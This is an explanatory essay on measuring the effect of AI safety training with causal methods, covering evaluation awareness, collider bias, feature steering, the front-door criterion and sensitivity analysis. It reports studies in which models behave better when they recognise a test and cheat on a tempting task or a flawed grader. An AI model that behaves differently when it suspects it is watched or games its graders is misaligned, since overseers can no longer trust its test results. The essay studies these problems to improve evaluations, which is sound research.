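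Testers who don't know the training data are unlikely to think of the right cue. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of recipes for poisonous fish dishes and ordinary recipes for other food. When fish dishes made up 20% of the recipes, none of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer can look up the contexts in which bad examples occurred during training and add similar ones to the test.

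### Recognition of the test

Suppose that a model gives harmful responses 10% of the time when it is unaware of being in a test and 2% of the time when it is aware. Safety training changes neither rate, but it raises the share of test responses in which the model is aware from 10% to 60%. The measured rates are:

- before: 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 2% = 9.2%
- after: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%

The measured rate falls by 4 percentage points. If the model never suspects a test in real use, the harmful-output rate there is 10% both before and after. If the training also makes it suspicious of some real users, so that the share of aware responses in real use rises from 1% to 6%, the rate there falls from 9.92% to 9.52%. The training then has a real benefit, but only a tenth of the apparent one. (All these numbers are invented.)

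Running more tests of the same kind can't solve this. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that when behaviour can depend on signs of testing, models can produce identical test results and still behave differently outside the tests. To illustrate this, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model to comply fully when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation. The model complied less reliably when the prompt only implied one. The proof shows that this problem is possible but doesn't estimate how often ordinary safety training produces it.

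There is evidence that training changes a model's awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured this awareness in six open-weight models in two ways. To measure internal awareness, they compared the models' internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They used the average difference as a probe, which scores how test-like the model's internal representation of a new prompt is. To measure stated awareness, they had GPT-5.4 check the models' responses for signs that the model thought it was in a test.

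At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, which means it ranked a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen prompt from a real user more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of test awareness. The probe's scores were also nearly unrelated to signs of awareness in the responses from prompt to prompt. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model and at every layer, about the same as for probes pointing in random directions.

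For the two Olmo3 models, Heidari and colleagues repeated the measurements after each stage of training. The probe already worked to some extent in the base models, improved markedly after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and then stayed about the same. Stated awareness followed a less regular course:

| Last stage of training | Olmo3-7B, responses with any sign of awareness | Olmo3-32B, responses with any sign of awareness |
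|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning training | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. The larger model showed more signs after reasoning training, perhaps partly because its written reasoning was longer and gave it more chances to mention a test. These training stages also teach much more than safety, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of safety training on awareness. Nobody graded the responses for harm, so the table gives no information about the next arrow, from awareness to behaviour.

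Evaluation awareness and safety scores have also risen together in commercial models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, and that explicit statements of evaluation awareness were significantly more common in its outputs than in those of earlier models. Anthropic also found hints of awareness in Claude Opus 4.8 that appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects". OpenAI believes awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

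In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) complains that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of that influence. The card does report how common awareness was. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

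Even if awareness of the test prevented all misbehaviour, an increase in awareness from 36% to 43% of transcripts would reduce misbehaviour by about 11%, because the share of transcripts open to misbehaviour would fall from 64% to 57%. If misbehaviour halved between the two models, the drop would therefore need another explanation as well. This calculation assumes that the judge caught every relevant case, that awareness has the same effect in both models, and that transcripts in which the model recognised the test would otherwise be no more likely than the rest to contain misbehaviour.

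Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in similar production situations where they met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was about.

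Hsu and Arnesen then intervened on the prompt. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change the success rate, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. A safety measure could therefore improve the measured rate by making a model better at guessing what a test is for, even if the model recognises tests no more often than before.

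### The controlled direct effect

To find out what a safety measure does apart from its influence on awareness, one has to hold awareness fixed. Let A = 1 if the model is aware of the test and A = 0 if it is not. The controlled direct effect of the measure at awareness level a is

CDE(a) = E(Y* | do(X = 1), do(A = a)) − E(Y* | do(X = 0), do(A = a))

This definition involves two interventions, one that sets the safety measure and one that sets awareness to the same value in both models. In the example above, CDE(0) is 10% − 10% = 0 and CDE(1) is 2% − 2% = 0, so the whole 4-point drop comes from the rise in awareness.

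The effect of safety training can also differ depending on whether the model is aware of the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models are aware in half of their test responses. Safety training lowers the harmful-output rate from 8% to 2% when the model is aware and leaves it at 10% when the model is unaware, so CDE(1) is a drop of 6 points and CDE(0) is zero. The overall measured rate falls from 9% to 6%. A team that only checked whether the new model recognised tests more often would find no change and might wrongly conclude that awareness didn't matter.

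A developer usually needs CDE(0), since models presumably have less reason to suspect a test in ordinary use. CDE(0) equals the effect on Y only if the model never suspects a test in real use and the test prompts are typical of real requests. The prompts must also be new to the model, because holding awareness fixed doesn't block the path through familiarity. Given Hsu and Arnesen's results, a description of an intervention that makes the model "aware" should also include what the model believes the test is for.

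A small experiment by the LessWrong user peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, comes close to measuring the effect at two levels of awareness. It gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
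|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's cheating rate was lower by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 points with it, so removing that one sentence halves the improvement. The 23 points may not equal CDE(0), because the task was an obvious trap that Fable 5.2 may sometimes have recognised even without the line. It did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. The results also cover a whole model update, not one safety measure, and peralice calls them very tentative after only a couple of days' work.

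### Comparing only the unaware responses

It is tempting to estimate CDE(0) by throwing out all the responses in which the model was aware and comparing the rest. But this selects on a variable that the safety training affects. Awareness also depends on the prompt, and the prompt affects how harmful the response is:

safety training → awareness ← type of prompt → harmful response

Awareness is a collider on this path, so selecting on it makes the training appear related to harm even if the training has no direct effect on harm.

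Suppose that a test has 100 elaborate jailbreaks and 100 plain questions. An unaware model, with or without the training, gives harmful responses to 16% of the jailbreaks and 4% of the plain questions. An aware model gives harmful responses to 2% of either. Jailbreaks are easier to recognise as tests, and safety training makes the model better at recognising both types. (All of this is invented.)

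| | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks recognised, of 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Plain questions recognised, of 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful-output rate, all responses | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Harmful-output rate, unaware responses only | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| Harmful-output rate with awareness switched off | 10% | 10% |

The training doesn't reduce harm when the model is unaware of the test, yet harm is still 3.8 points lower among the trained model's unaware responses. This is because the trained model recognises most of the jailbreaks as tests, so few of these difficult prompts remain among its unaware responses. Intervening to switch awareness off keeps all 200 prompts in the comparison and correctly shows no such effect.

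Adjusting for the type of prompt would also work here, since the unaware rates within each type are the same for both models. In general, adjustment requires measuring every common cause of awareness and harm. Some of these causes may arise while the model is writing its response, so they can't be measured from the prompt. For example, if the model happens to reason carefully about a request, it may be more likely both to notice the test and to see the danger.

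Some testing tools make a similar selection automatically. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used Petri, in which one model plays the user and the surroundings for the model under test. That model can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and it often does so after the tested model refuses or mentions being tested. An analyst who reads only the final version of each conversation has therefore partly selected on awareness. The paper reports results for the last version, any version and the average over all versions, so that readers can see the difference.

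In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 17.1% for a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither model sabotaged the safety research it was asked to help with, so the study can't be used to compare sabotage rates between responses that mentioned a test and responses that didn't.

Sorting responses by whether they mention the test has a further problem, because a model can be aware of the test without mentioning it. In the first example, the measured rates were 9.2% and 5.2%. If only one in ten aware responses mentions the test, removing the responses that mention it changes the rates to 9.3% and 5.4%. The false drop is almost as large as before because most of the aware responses are still in the sample.

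### Changing what the model recognises

Developers can use steering to intervene on a model's awareness of being tested. They add or subtract a pattern of internal activity while the model writes its response. Anthropic did this when it assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had become more aware of evaluations during post-training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that steering made the model mention evaluations less often and sometimes increased its rate of misaligned responses.

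*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, including some linked to fake or suspicious content. With some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had also mentioned tests less and misbehaved more than the unmodified model. Part of the improvement between the two models may therefore have come from the newer one recognising tests.

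Steering may change other things besides awareness, though:

steering → awareness → harmful response
steering → other features → harmful response

A feature that responds to suspicious content may help a model detect both tests and dangerous requests from real users. Suppressing it could then cause harmful responses because the model fails to detect the danger, and the team would overestimate the role of test awareness. Steering with random patterns of the same strength would show how much damage comes from the disturbance alone, but it wouldn't separate the feature's two functions.

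Strong steering can also break a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some settings. A grader would presumably pass an empty response as harmless, so a team should exclude such settings before comparing rates. Weak steering may not remove awareness at all. In the same study, steering towards awareness made three of the four models tested talk about evaluations more, but steering away from it had no consistent effect, since they rarely mentioned evaluations to begin with.

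Steering only the new model is not enough to calculate CDE(0). If its harmful-output rate rises from 5% to 8% with awareness suppressed, awareness was keeping the rate down, but that doesn't tell us what the safety training did. The old model needs the same treatment. If its rate rises from 9% to 11%, the training lowers the rate by 3 points with awareness suppressed, compared with 4 points in the ordinary test. (Again, the figures are invented.)

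Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in their test. They took tasks from their institute's real use of the assistant, ran them in this setting, and asked models to tell the results from records of the real use. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models they checked in this way judged the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, even in the improved setting.

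That remaining awareness comes from the task itself, not from an unrealistic test environment. Souly and colleagues argue that it needn't invalidate a test if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be suspicious there too. But some of the most important tests concern high-stakes situations in which nobody has yet used the models. For common requests, evaluators can replay real conversations, as Williams and colleagues do, which gives the model fewer reasons to suspect a test.

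Each of these methods needs a way to tell whether it has removed awareness. A low score on a probe might mean that the model is unaware, or that the probe missed its awareness. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that researchers can validate a probe, or a count of what models say, only with deployment data, which tests were supposed to make unnecessary. A developer can collect these data in a randomised rollout and measure Y directly if the behaviour is common and not too dangerous, but it can't responsibly do so for a harm that must never happen.

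*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of specific tests and oversight methods from the pretraining data. Cam describes the case as mostly conceptual, with experiments still under way. Such a filter could easily make a model's scores look worse. In the first example, reducing awareness from 60% to 10% would raise the measured rate from 5.2% to 9.2%, even though the model would be no more harmful to users it never suspected of testing it.

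## When can the front-door criterion help?

When nobody has recorded an important common cause of the safety measure and the outcome, Pearl's front-door criterion can sometimes identify the effect by using a mediator (M). The simplest graph that satisfies the criterion is

U → X and U → Y
X → M → Y

where U is the unrecorded common cause. The backdoor path X ← U → Y is open, and an analyst without data on U can't close it. But U has no arrow into M, so the analyst can estimate the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y separately, then combine them.

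### The conditions and the formula

Pearl proved that data on X, M and Y are enough to identify the effect if M, which can be one variable or several, meets three conditions:

- M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, so the measure has no other way of affecting the outcome;
- no backdoor path between X and M is open;
- X blocks every backdoor path between M and Y.

The effect is then

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | x) Σx′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

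This is two backdoor adjustments in sequence, as Gupta, Lipton and Childers (2020), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Observed Confounders and Mediators*, set out. The first gives the effect of X on M. The only backdoor path between them is X ← U → Y ← M, and the collider at Y blocks it, so no adjustment is necessary:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

The next adjustment gives the effect of M on Y. The path M ← X ← U → Y is open, but X lies on it and the analyst has data on X. Adjusting for X gives

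P(y | do(m)) = Σx′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

Here x is the value that we set, and x′ runs over all the values of X in the data.

Finally, because X affects Y only through M, setting X has the same effect on Y as setting M to the values that X would have produced:

P(y | do(x)) = Σm P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(m))

Substituting the two earlier results gives the front-door formula.

The formula adjusts for U without containing it. Among cases with the same value of X, M is independent of U, so the rate P(y | x′, m) is an average over the values of U in the group with X = x′. Weighting these rates by group size then gives an average over the values of U in the whole population.

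The backdoor criterion forbids adjusting for M because M is a descendant of X. Pearl noted that most of the statistical literature warned against using such variables at all when estimating a total effect. The front-door formula uses such a variable safely because it adjusts in two stages.

### An output filter that doesn't always run

Suppose that a company sells access to a model and offers its customers an optional output filter. Each customer decides whether to have the filter (X), but the capacity of the company's servers determines whether it actually runs on a given request (M). Some customers have riskier users than others, and the company has no record of this risk (U). The graph is:

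customer risk → choice of filter
customer risk → harmful outputs
choice of filter → filter runs → harmful outputs

High-risk and low-risk customers are equally common and send equally many requests. The filter appeals more to risky customers, so 80% of the high-risk ones choose it, compared with 20% of the low-risk ones. It runs on 90% of the requests from customers who chose it. The company also tests it on a random 10% of everyone else's requests. For high-risk customers, 10% of responses are harmful without the filter running and 4% with it. For low-risk customers, the rates are 2% and 1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

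Without data on risk, the analyst sees only this:

| Customer chose the filter | Filter ran | Share of all requests | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 45% | 3.4% |
| Yes | No | 5% | 8.4% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 1.6% |
| No | No | 45% | 3.6% |

The raw rate is 0.9 × 3.4% + 0.1 × 8.4% = 3.90% for customers who chose the filter and 0.1 × 1.6% + 0.9 × 3.6% = 3.40% for the others, so the filter seems to increase harmful outputs.

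To apply the front-door formula, the analyst first finds the effect of running the filter, giving each group of customers its share of all requests, which is one half:

- filter runs: 0.5 × 3.4% + 0.5 × 1.6% = 2.5%
- filter doesn't run: 0.5 × 8.4% + 0.5 × 3.6% = 6.0%

The analyst then weights these two rates by how often the filter runs under each choice:

- everyone chooses the filter: 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 6.0% = 2.85%
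- nobody chooses it: 0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × 6.0% = 5.65%

Choosing the filter therefore lowers the harmful-output rate by 2.8 percentage points. We can check this because we invented the customers. If everyone chose the filter, the rate would be 4.6% for high-risk customers and 1.1% for low-risk customers, which average 2.85%. If nobody chose it, the rates would be 9.4% and 1.9%, which average 5.65%.

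The first of these calculations needs to adjust for X. Without that adjustment, comparing all requests on which the filter ran with all those on which it didn't gives rates of 3.22% and 4.08%. This drop of 0.86 points is much smaller than the true drop of 3.5 points because most of the filtered requests come from risky customers.

The formula also needs overlap, meaning that the filter must sometimes run and sometimes not run in both groups of customers. If the company stopped its random tests, customers who hadn't chosen the filter would have no filtered requests. The analyst could then find only the effect on customers who did choose it. Their actual rate is 3.9%, and it would be 8.4% without the filter, a difference of 4.5 points. This effect is larger than 2.8 points partly because these customers are riskier, and partly because without the tests the filter would never run for people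 who hadn't chosen it. If the filter always ran when chosen and never otherwise, X and M would be identical and the method would fail completely.

Precision also depends on how closely M follows X. Gupta and colleagues show that, in a linear model, the front-door estimate is most precise when M has a moderate amount of random variation of its own. If M has very little, its effect is hard to separate from that of X, and if it has a lot, the effect of X on M is hard to measure.

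A company that stores its model's unfiltered drafts can measure the filter's effect by running it on them, so the front-door formula is for an analyst who has only the logs.

### The same structure in ride sharing

In *The Paper of How*, Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024) applied the criterion to about 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could agree to share the car with a stranger for a lower fare. Those who agreed tipped on 8.7% of rides, compared with 20.4% for other passengers. Sharing a car may make people less generous, or people who tip little may tend to choose the cheaper service.

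The passenger chooses whether to allow sharing (X), but the ride is shared (M) only if an algorithm finds a match. About 70% of the rides whose passengers agreed to share were shared. The chance of a match depends on the time and place, which may also affect tips, so the researchers compared rides with the same origin and destination area in the same two-hour slot, and adjusted for the fare. Someone analysing the output filter would need a similar adjustment if the servers were busiest in the evening and risky requests also tended to arrive then.

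With those adjustments but no mediator, agreeing to share appeared to lower the chance of a tip by 6.3 percentage points. The front-door estimate was a drop of 0.8 points. In a linear model, the front-door formula becomes a product of two effects. Agreeing raised the chance of actually sharing by 67.7 points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points, which gives a drop of about 0.677 × 1.15 = 0.78 points. So most of the original gap came from differences between passengers who agree to share and those who don't. When the researchers left X out of the regression for M's effect on tips, the result was closer to the raw estimate, as in the filter example.

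The adjustment for fares is the weakest part of this analysis, because the fare depends partly on the choice to share. Bellemare and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result but argue that the bias is probably small. Their overall conclusion was the same without the adjustment. The estimate also applies only to passengers who agreed to share, since nobody else shared a ride.

They suggest that technology companies could use the method wherever users choose X and an algorithm then determines M. This requires internal data and detailed knowledge of the algorithm's inputs, which outsiders rarely have.

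### If the mediator is a blocked response

Suppose that the company's logs don't record whether the filter ran, but do record whether it blocked a response. This may look like an even better mediator, because blocking responses is how the filter prevents harm. But a filter blocks a response because of what is in it, and risky customers' requests produce more drafts that need blocking:

choice of filter ← customer risk → harmful draft → response blocked
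response blocked ← harmful draft → harmful output

The first line is an open backdoor path between X and M, which the criterion doesn't allow. The second is a backdoor path between M and Y that X doesn't block. This second path would remain even if all customers were equally risky.

The error can be large. Suppose the filter in the invented example blocks only harmful responses. It then blocks 4.5% of responses for customers who chose it and 0.2% for the others. Blocked responses do no harm. Among unblocked responses, the harmful share is 4.08% for customers who chose the filter and 3.41% for the others. From these figures, the front-door formula gives 3.58% with the filter and 3.74% without it, a drop of 0.16 points instead of 2.8.

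*Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (Guo, Wen and Shpitser, 2026) studies graphs in which a hidden variable affects the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. In such graphs, the effect generally can't be identified from X, M and Y alone. The paper proves that it can be identified if the analyst also has two suitable proxies, which are variables that carry information about the hidden one. A customer's industry and its history of complaints might serve as proxies for risk.

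However, the proxies must be unrelated to certain other variables once we know the hidden variable, and they must vary enough with it, which the data can't confirm. In the filter example, they would also have to account for differences between drafts written for the same customer, which a customer's industry can't do. It would be much easier to start recording whether the filter ran.

### An internal refusal feature as the mediator

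With safety training, the obvious place to look for a mediator is inside the model. Researchers can measure patterns of internal activity that go with refusing a request, so an analyst might hope to use this graph:

safety training → refusal feature → harmful outputs

Each case is a training run, and M is the average strength of the feature when the model reads harmful requests.

Safety training probably works in other ways too. It can teach a model to redirect a request instead of refusing it, or to leave the dangerous details out of an otherwise helpful answer. If the outcome is a test score, training might also affect it through evaluation awareness. The front-door formula would miss any effect that doesn't pass through the refusal feature. An analyst could add more internal features to M, but all of them would have to meet the backdoor-path conditions.

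Those conditions are the bigger obstacle. Suppose that the unrecorded common cause is the data mix (D). It affects outputs by shaping the model's weights, and the refusal feature depends on the same weights. The graph should therefore include:

D → safety training
D → refusal feature
D → harmful outputs

This opens the paths safety training ← D → refusal feature and refusal feature ← D → harmful outputs. In the filter example, we could reasonably assume that customer risk didn't affect whether the filter ran, because the company's servers determined that independently of the request. We can't assume the same kind of independence for a feature inside the model, because the data that formed the model also shaped the feature.

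The formula can then give a nonzero effect when the true effect is zero. In the invented training runs from the first section, safety training did nothing but went to four-fifths of the clean runs and one-fifth of the rough ones. The harmful-output rate was 2% in clean runs and 10% in rough ones. Suppose the refusal feature has no influence on harmful outputs but is strong in 90% of the clean runs and 10% of the rough ones, whether or not they had safety training. With many such runs, the front-door formula gives a harmful-output rate of 4.7% with safety training and 7.3% without it. This false drop of 2.6 percentage points is smaller than the raw difference of 4.8.

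If the analyst knew the data mix, adjusting for it would fix this. But backdoor adjustment would then work too, so the analyst wouldn't need a mediator.

Steering the feature is a partial solution. Because steering intervenes on M, researchers can use it to estimate the effect of M on Y without relying on X to block backdoor paths. The data mix would still confound the effect of safety training on the feature. A controlled pair of training runs could measure that effect, but the same pair would also directly measure the effect of the training on harmful outputs.

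When users choose between models, the response is a more promising mediator. In the graph from *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, the response meets all three of Pearl's front-door conditions within each context, so the effect of switching models is in principle identifiable from the logs alone.

The problem is a lack of overlap. For each response, the formula requires outcomes from users who chose each model, but two models almost never write the same long answer. An analyst could group similar responses, for example by length and by whether they are refusals. But if anything else about the text affects the outcome, the groups no longer intercept every path from the model to the outcome.

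### Why researchers rarely use the criterion

Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* that the criterion has received little attention mainly because people worry that its assumptions are too restrictive. The statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth raised this worry when Pearl published the criterion in 1995. They replied that it requires an unobserved cause of X and Y to have no direct effect on the mediator, and that such cases "seem likely to be exceptional".

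Pearl illustrated the criterion with smoking (X), tar in the lungs (M) and lung cancer (Y). The unrecorded common cause was a gene that might both create a craving for nicotine and cause cancer. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), the economist Guido Imbens reviews the problems with this example, including three raised by the statistician David Freedman: the gene might also affect how much tar builds up, smoking might cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and nobody can accurately measure the tar in a living person's lungs. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer.

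All four have counterparts for the refusal feature. The data mix corresponds to the gene, redirecting requests bypasses the mediator, and a probe may measure the feature inaccurately. The counterpart of the workplace is some other part of training, such as the fine-tuning examples for ordinary helpfulness, that could affect both the feature and harmful outputs.

Imbens also compares the front-door criterion with instrumental variables, a method more familiar to economists. An instrument, such as a lottery, affects who gets the treatment but has no other connection to the outcome. Both methods assume that one variable affects another only through a third. But researchers can randomise an instrument, which guarantees that it shares no common cause with the outcome. Imbens argues that no design can guarantee this for a front-door mediator, so the assumption will be controversial in many applications.

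This argument is convincing for tar but weaker for software, where a company can randomise whether a filter runs. If it does, the front-door formula converts the result of that experiment into the effect of the customer's choice, which is still useful because the company may be unable to randomise the choice itself. The method is therefore most credible when something close to an experiment has already been done.

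Pearl has not defended the smoking example in detail. In *The Book of Why*, as Imbens quotes it, he defers to cancer specialists on whether the graph is realistic. In his reply to Imbens, *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics* (2020), Pearl concedes that there is "much truth" in the complaint that users of causal graphs had shown economists few convincing applications. He attributes the shortage to economists' rejection of graphs and does not answer the objections to the front-door criterion.

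Glynn and Kashin used the front-door criterion to study a job training programme, with signing up as X and enrolling as M. They acknowledged that the assumptions don't hold, since people who sign up and then enrol may be more motivated than those who drop out. Even so, Bellemare and colleagues report that the estimates came close to those from an experiment, and Gupta and colleagues report that they had less bias than backdoor estimates. This is encouraging, but researchers usually don't have an experiment to check their estimates against.

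Breum and colleagues describe two medical examples. The first is a study of mobile stroke units, ambulances that can begin treatment before the patient reaches hospital. Nobody recorded how crews decided whether to wait for such a unit, so the researchers used the time until clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator. The second study estimates how much chronic pain increases mortality through opioid prescriptions. Pain can presumably shorten lives in other ways, such as by making people less active, so this result is easier to accept as a partial effect than as the total effect.

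### Weaker assumptions

Later work allows for some violations of Pearl's conditions. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) allows recorded variables to affect X, M and Y. The analyst applies the formula within each level of those variables and then averages the results, as with the time of day in the filter example.

If the measure also works by a route that bypasses the mediator, the formula can still have a meaning. Suppose that customers who choose the output filter also get a stricter system prompt, which halves their harmful-output rate whether or not the filter runs. The true effect of choosing the filter is now a fall from 5.65% to about 1.43%, or 4.2 points. The front-door formula gives a fall from 3.68% to 1.88%, or 1.8 points. (These are again invented figures.)

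The 1.8 points are the gain from running the filter on 90% of all requests instead of 10%, with each customer keeping their current system prompt. A company deciding whether to buy more server capacity might want this number. Fulcher and colleagues introduced this interpretation, and Guo, Benkeser and Nabi also discuss it. It replaces the assumption that there is no other route with an assumption about how the potential values of the mediator and the outcome are related, which no experiment can check directly. The backdoor paths must still be closed, so the front-door criterion still doesn't work for the refusal feature under this interpretation.

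Other extensions deal with more complicated graphs. Breum and colleagues developed estimators for treatments and mediators that change over time, which would suit data from customers who turn the filter on and off from month to month. *Front-door Reducibility* (2025) describes when one can group the variables in a larger graph so that the ordinary criterion applies to the groups. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) gives a graph in which the front-door formula is correct even though the chosen variables fail Pearl's conditions, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

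### Testing the assumptions

An analyst can't test the front-door assumptions with data on X, M and Y alone. Bhattacharya and Nabi show in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022) that a fourth variable, which they call an anchor, can make a test possible. The anchor must be related to the treatment and must not affect the outcome directly.

In the filter example, suppose that the sign-up page had the filter's box ticked in advance for a random half of customers. Let Z record whether it was ticked. The advance tick makes customers more likely to choose the filter but doesn't otherwise affect their outputs. The analyst calculates the following quantity separately for each value of Z:

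Σx P(y | m, x, z) P(x | z)

If the front-door assumptions hold, this is the harmful-output rate we would get by setting M to m. It should be the same for both halves of the customers, because the tick can affect outputs only through whether the filter runs, which we have fixed.

Suppose that 80% of high-risk and 20% of low-risk customers choose the filter when the box is empty, and 90% and 40% do when it is ticked. In the original example, the quantity for requests without the filter running is 6.0% in both halves, so the assumptions pass the test. If choosing the filter also brings the stricter system prompt, it is 3.9% when the box was empty and 3.55% when it was ticked. The difference reveals that the choice affects outputs by another route. (The figures are invented.)

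A small difference like this takes a lot of data to detect, so a pass can just mean that the sample was too small. A failure can also be misleading, because the two halves would differ even with a perfect mediator if sales staff had ticked the box for customers who looked risky. The first tests of this kind depended on strong assumptions about the statistical model, but Guo, Benkeser and Nabi have since developed more flexible tests.

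## How much could an unmeasured confounder change the answer?

A variable that affects the treatment but has no direct effect on the outcome can also expose a missing confounder when there is no mediator. Take the engineer from the earlier example, whose free weeks affect whether a run gets safety training and have no other influence on the model. If nothing confounds the comparison, the graph is

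free week → safety training → harmful outputs

Pearl notes that nobody can test any one assumption in such a chain by itself, but together the assumptions have a testable implication. Among runs that got the training, the harmful-output rate should be the same for free weeks and busy weeks. The same should be true among runs that didn't get it.

Suppose that the graph is wrong because clean data makes the training more likely and also makes harmful outputs rarer. Half of the runs have clean data and a rate of 2%, the other half have rough data and a rate of 10%, and the training does nothing. These are the chances that a run gets the training (all invented):

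| | Clean data | Rough data |
|---|---|---|
| Free week | 90% | 50% |
| Busy week | 50% | 10% |

The harmful-output rate is then 4.9% for free weeks and 3.3% for busy ones among trained runs, and 8.7% and 7.1% among untrained runs. The rates differ because safety training is a collider between the engineer's calendar and the data mix. A run that got the training in a busy week, for example, usually had clean data. The team can see from these differences that the graph is wrong, even though it never recorded the data mix. But it can't tell which arrow is missing, because the same pattern could arise if free weeks affected outputs directly.

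Passing the test doesn't prove there is no confounder. A difference of 1.5 points is easy to miss with a few dozen runs. Two errors can also cancel. If the engineer spent free weeks fixing other faults, and this lowered the rate by 1.5 points, the difference would disappear even though the data mix still confounded the comparison. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) cites an argument that such exact coincidences are rare enough to ignore. But that is another assumption, in line with Pearl's principle that every causal conclusion rests on at least one assumption that observational data can't test.

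### Graphs that fit the same data

Most analysts don't have a variable like the engineer's calendar. If the graph has an arrow between every pair of recorded variables, it doesn't predict any independence, so there is nothing to test. Here are two such graphs for the 200 models with curated or uncurated data:

data mix → safety training
data mix → harmful outputs
safety training → harmful outputs

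and

safety training → data mix
data mix → harmful outputs
safety training → harmful outputs

The second graph would be right if developers decided on safety training first, and those that planned it were then more likely to curate their data. Verma and Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes are not linked. These graphs have the same links and no such colliders, so any dataset that fits one also fits the other.

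In the first graph, the data mix is a confounder, so the effect of safety training is the adjusted difference of 2 points. In the second, the data mix is a mediator, so the total effect is the raw difference of 10.4 points.

Finding out which decision came first would settle the choice between these two graphs, but time order isn't always enough. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, includes a graph with two hidden causes, which might look like this here:

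safety training ← caution → data mix ← purpose of the model → harmful outputs
safety training → harmful outputs

The data mix is a collider in this graph and has no effect on outputs. The same 200 models could have come from this graph, and the raw difference of 10.4 points would then be correct even if every developer had chosen its data first.

### Omitted-variable bias

Since the data can't rule out an unmeasured confounder, an analyst can ask how strong a confounder would have to be to produce the whole drop. This is called sensitivity analysis. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) traces it to a 1959 paper on smoking and lung cancer and gives a version for linear regression.

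Suppose nobody recorded the data mix of the 200 models, so the analyst has only the raw drop of 10.4 points. In a linear regression, the bias from leaving out a confounder is its "impact times its imbalance". The impact is how much the outcome differs between levels of the confounder, among cases with the same treatment. The imbalance is how much the confounder's frequency differs between the treated and untreated groups. For the data mix, the impact is 14 points and the imbalance is 0.6, so the bias is 8.4 points, as calculated earlier.

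Without those figures, the analyst can still work out which combinations of imbalance and impact would explain the whole result. A confounder with an imbalance of 0.6 would need an impact of 17.3 points, and one with an imbalance of 0.3 would need 34.7. A skeptic then has to argue that a confounder that strong is realistic, not just that one might exist.

An impact in points is hard to judge for a variable without natural units, such as a team's caution. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the formula in terms of shares of variation:

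bias = √(b × a / (1 − a)) × sY / sX

Here a is the share of the treatment's variation that the confounder explains, and sX is the treatment's standard deviation. Some variation in the outcome remains after accounting for the treatment. The confounder explains a share b of that remaining variation, and sY is its standard deviation. If the analyst has already adjusted for other variables, all four quantities refer to what is left after that adjustment.

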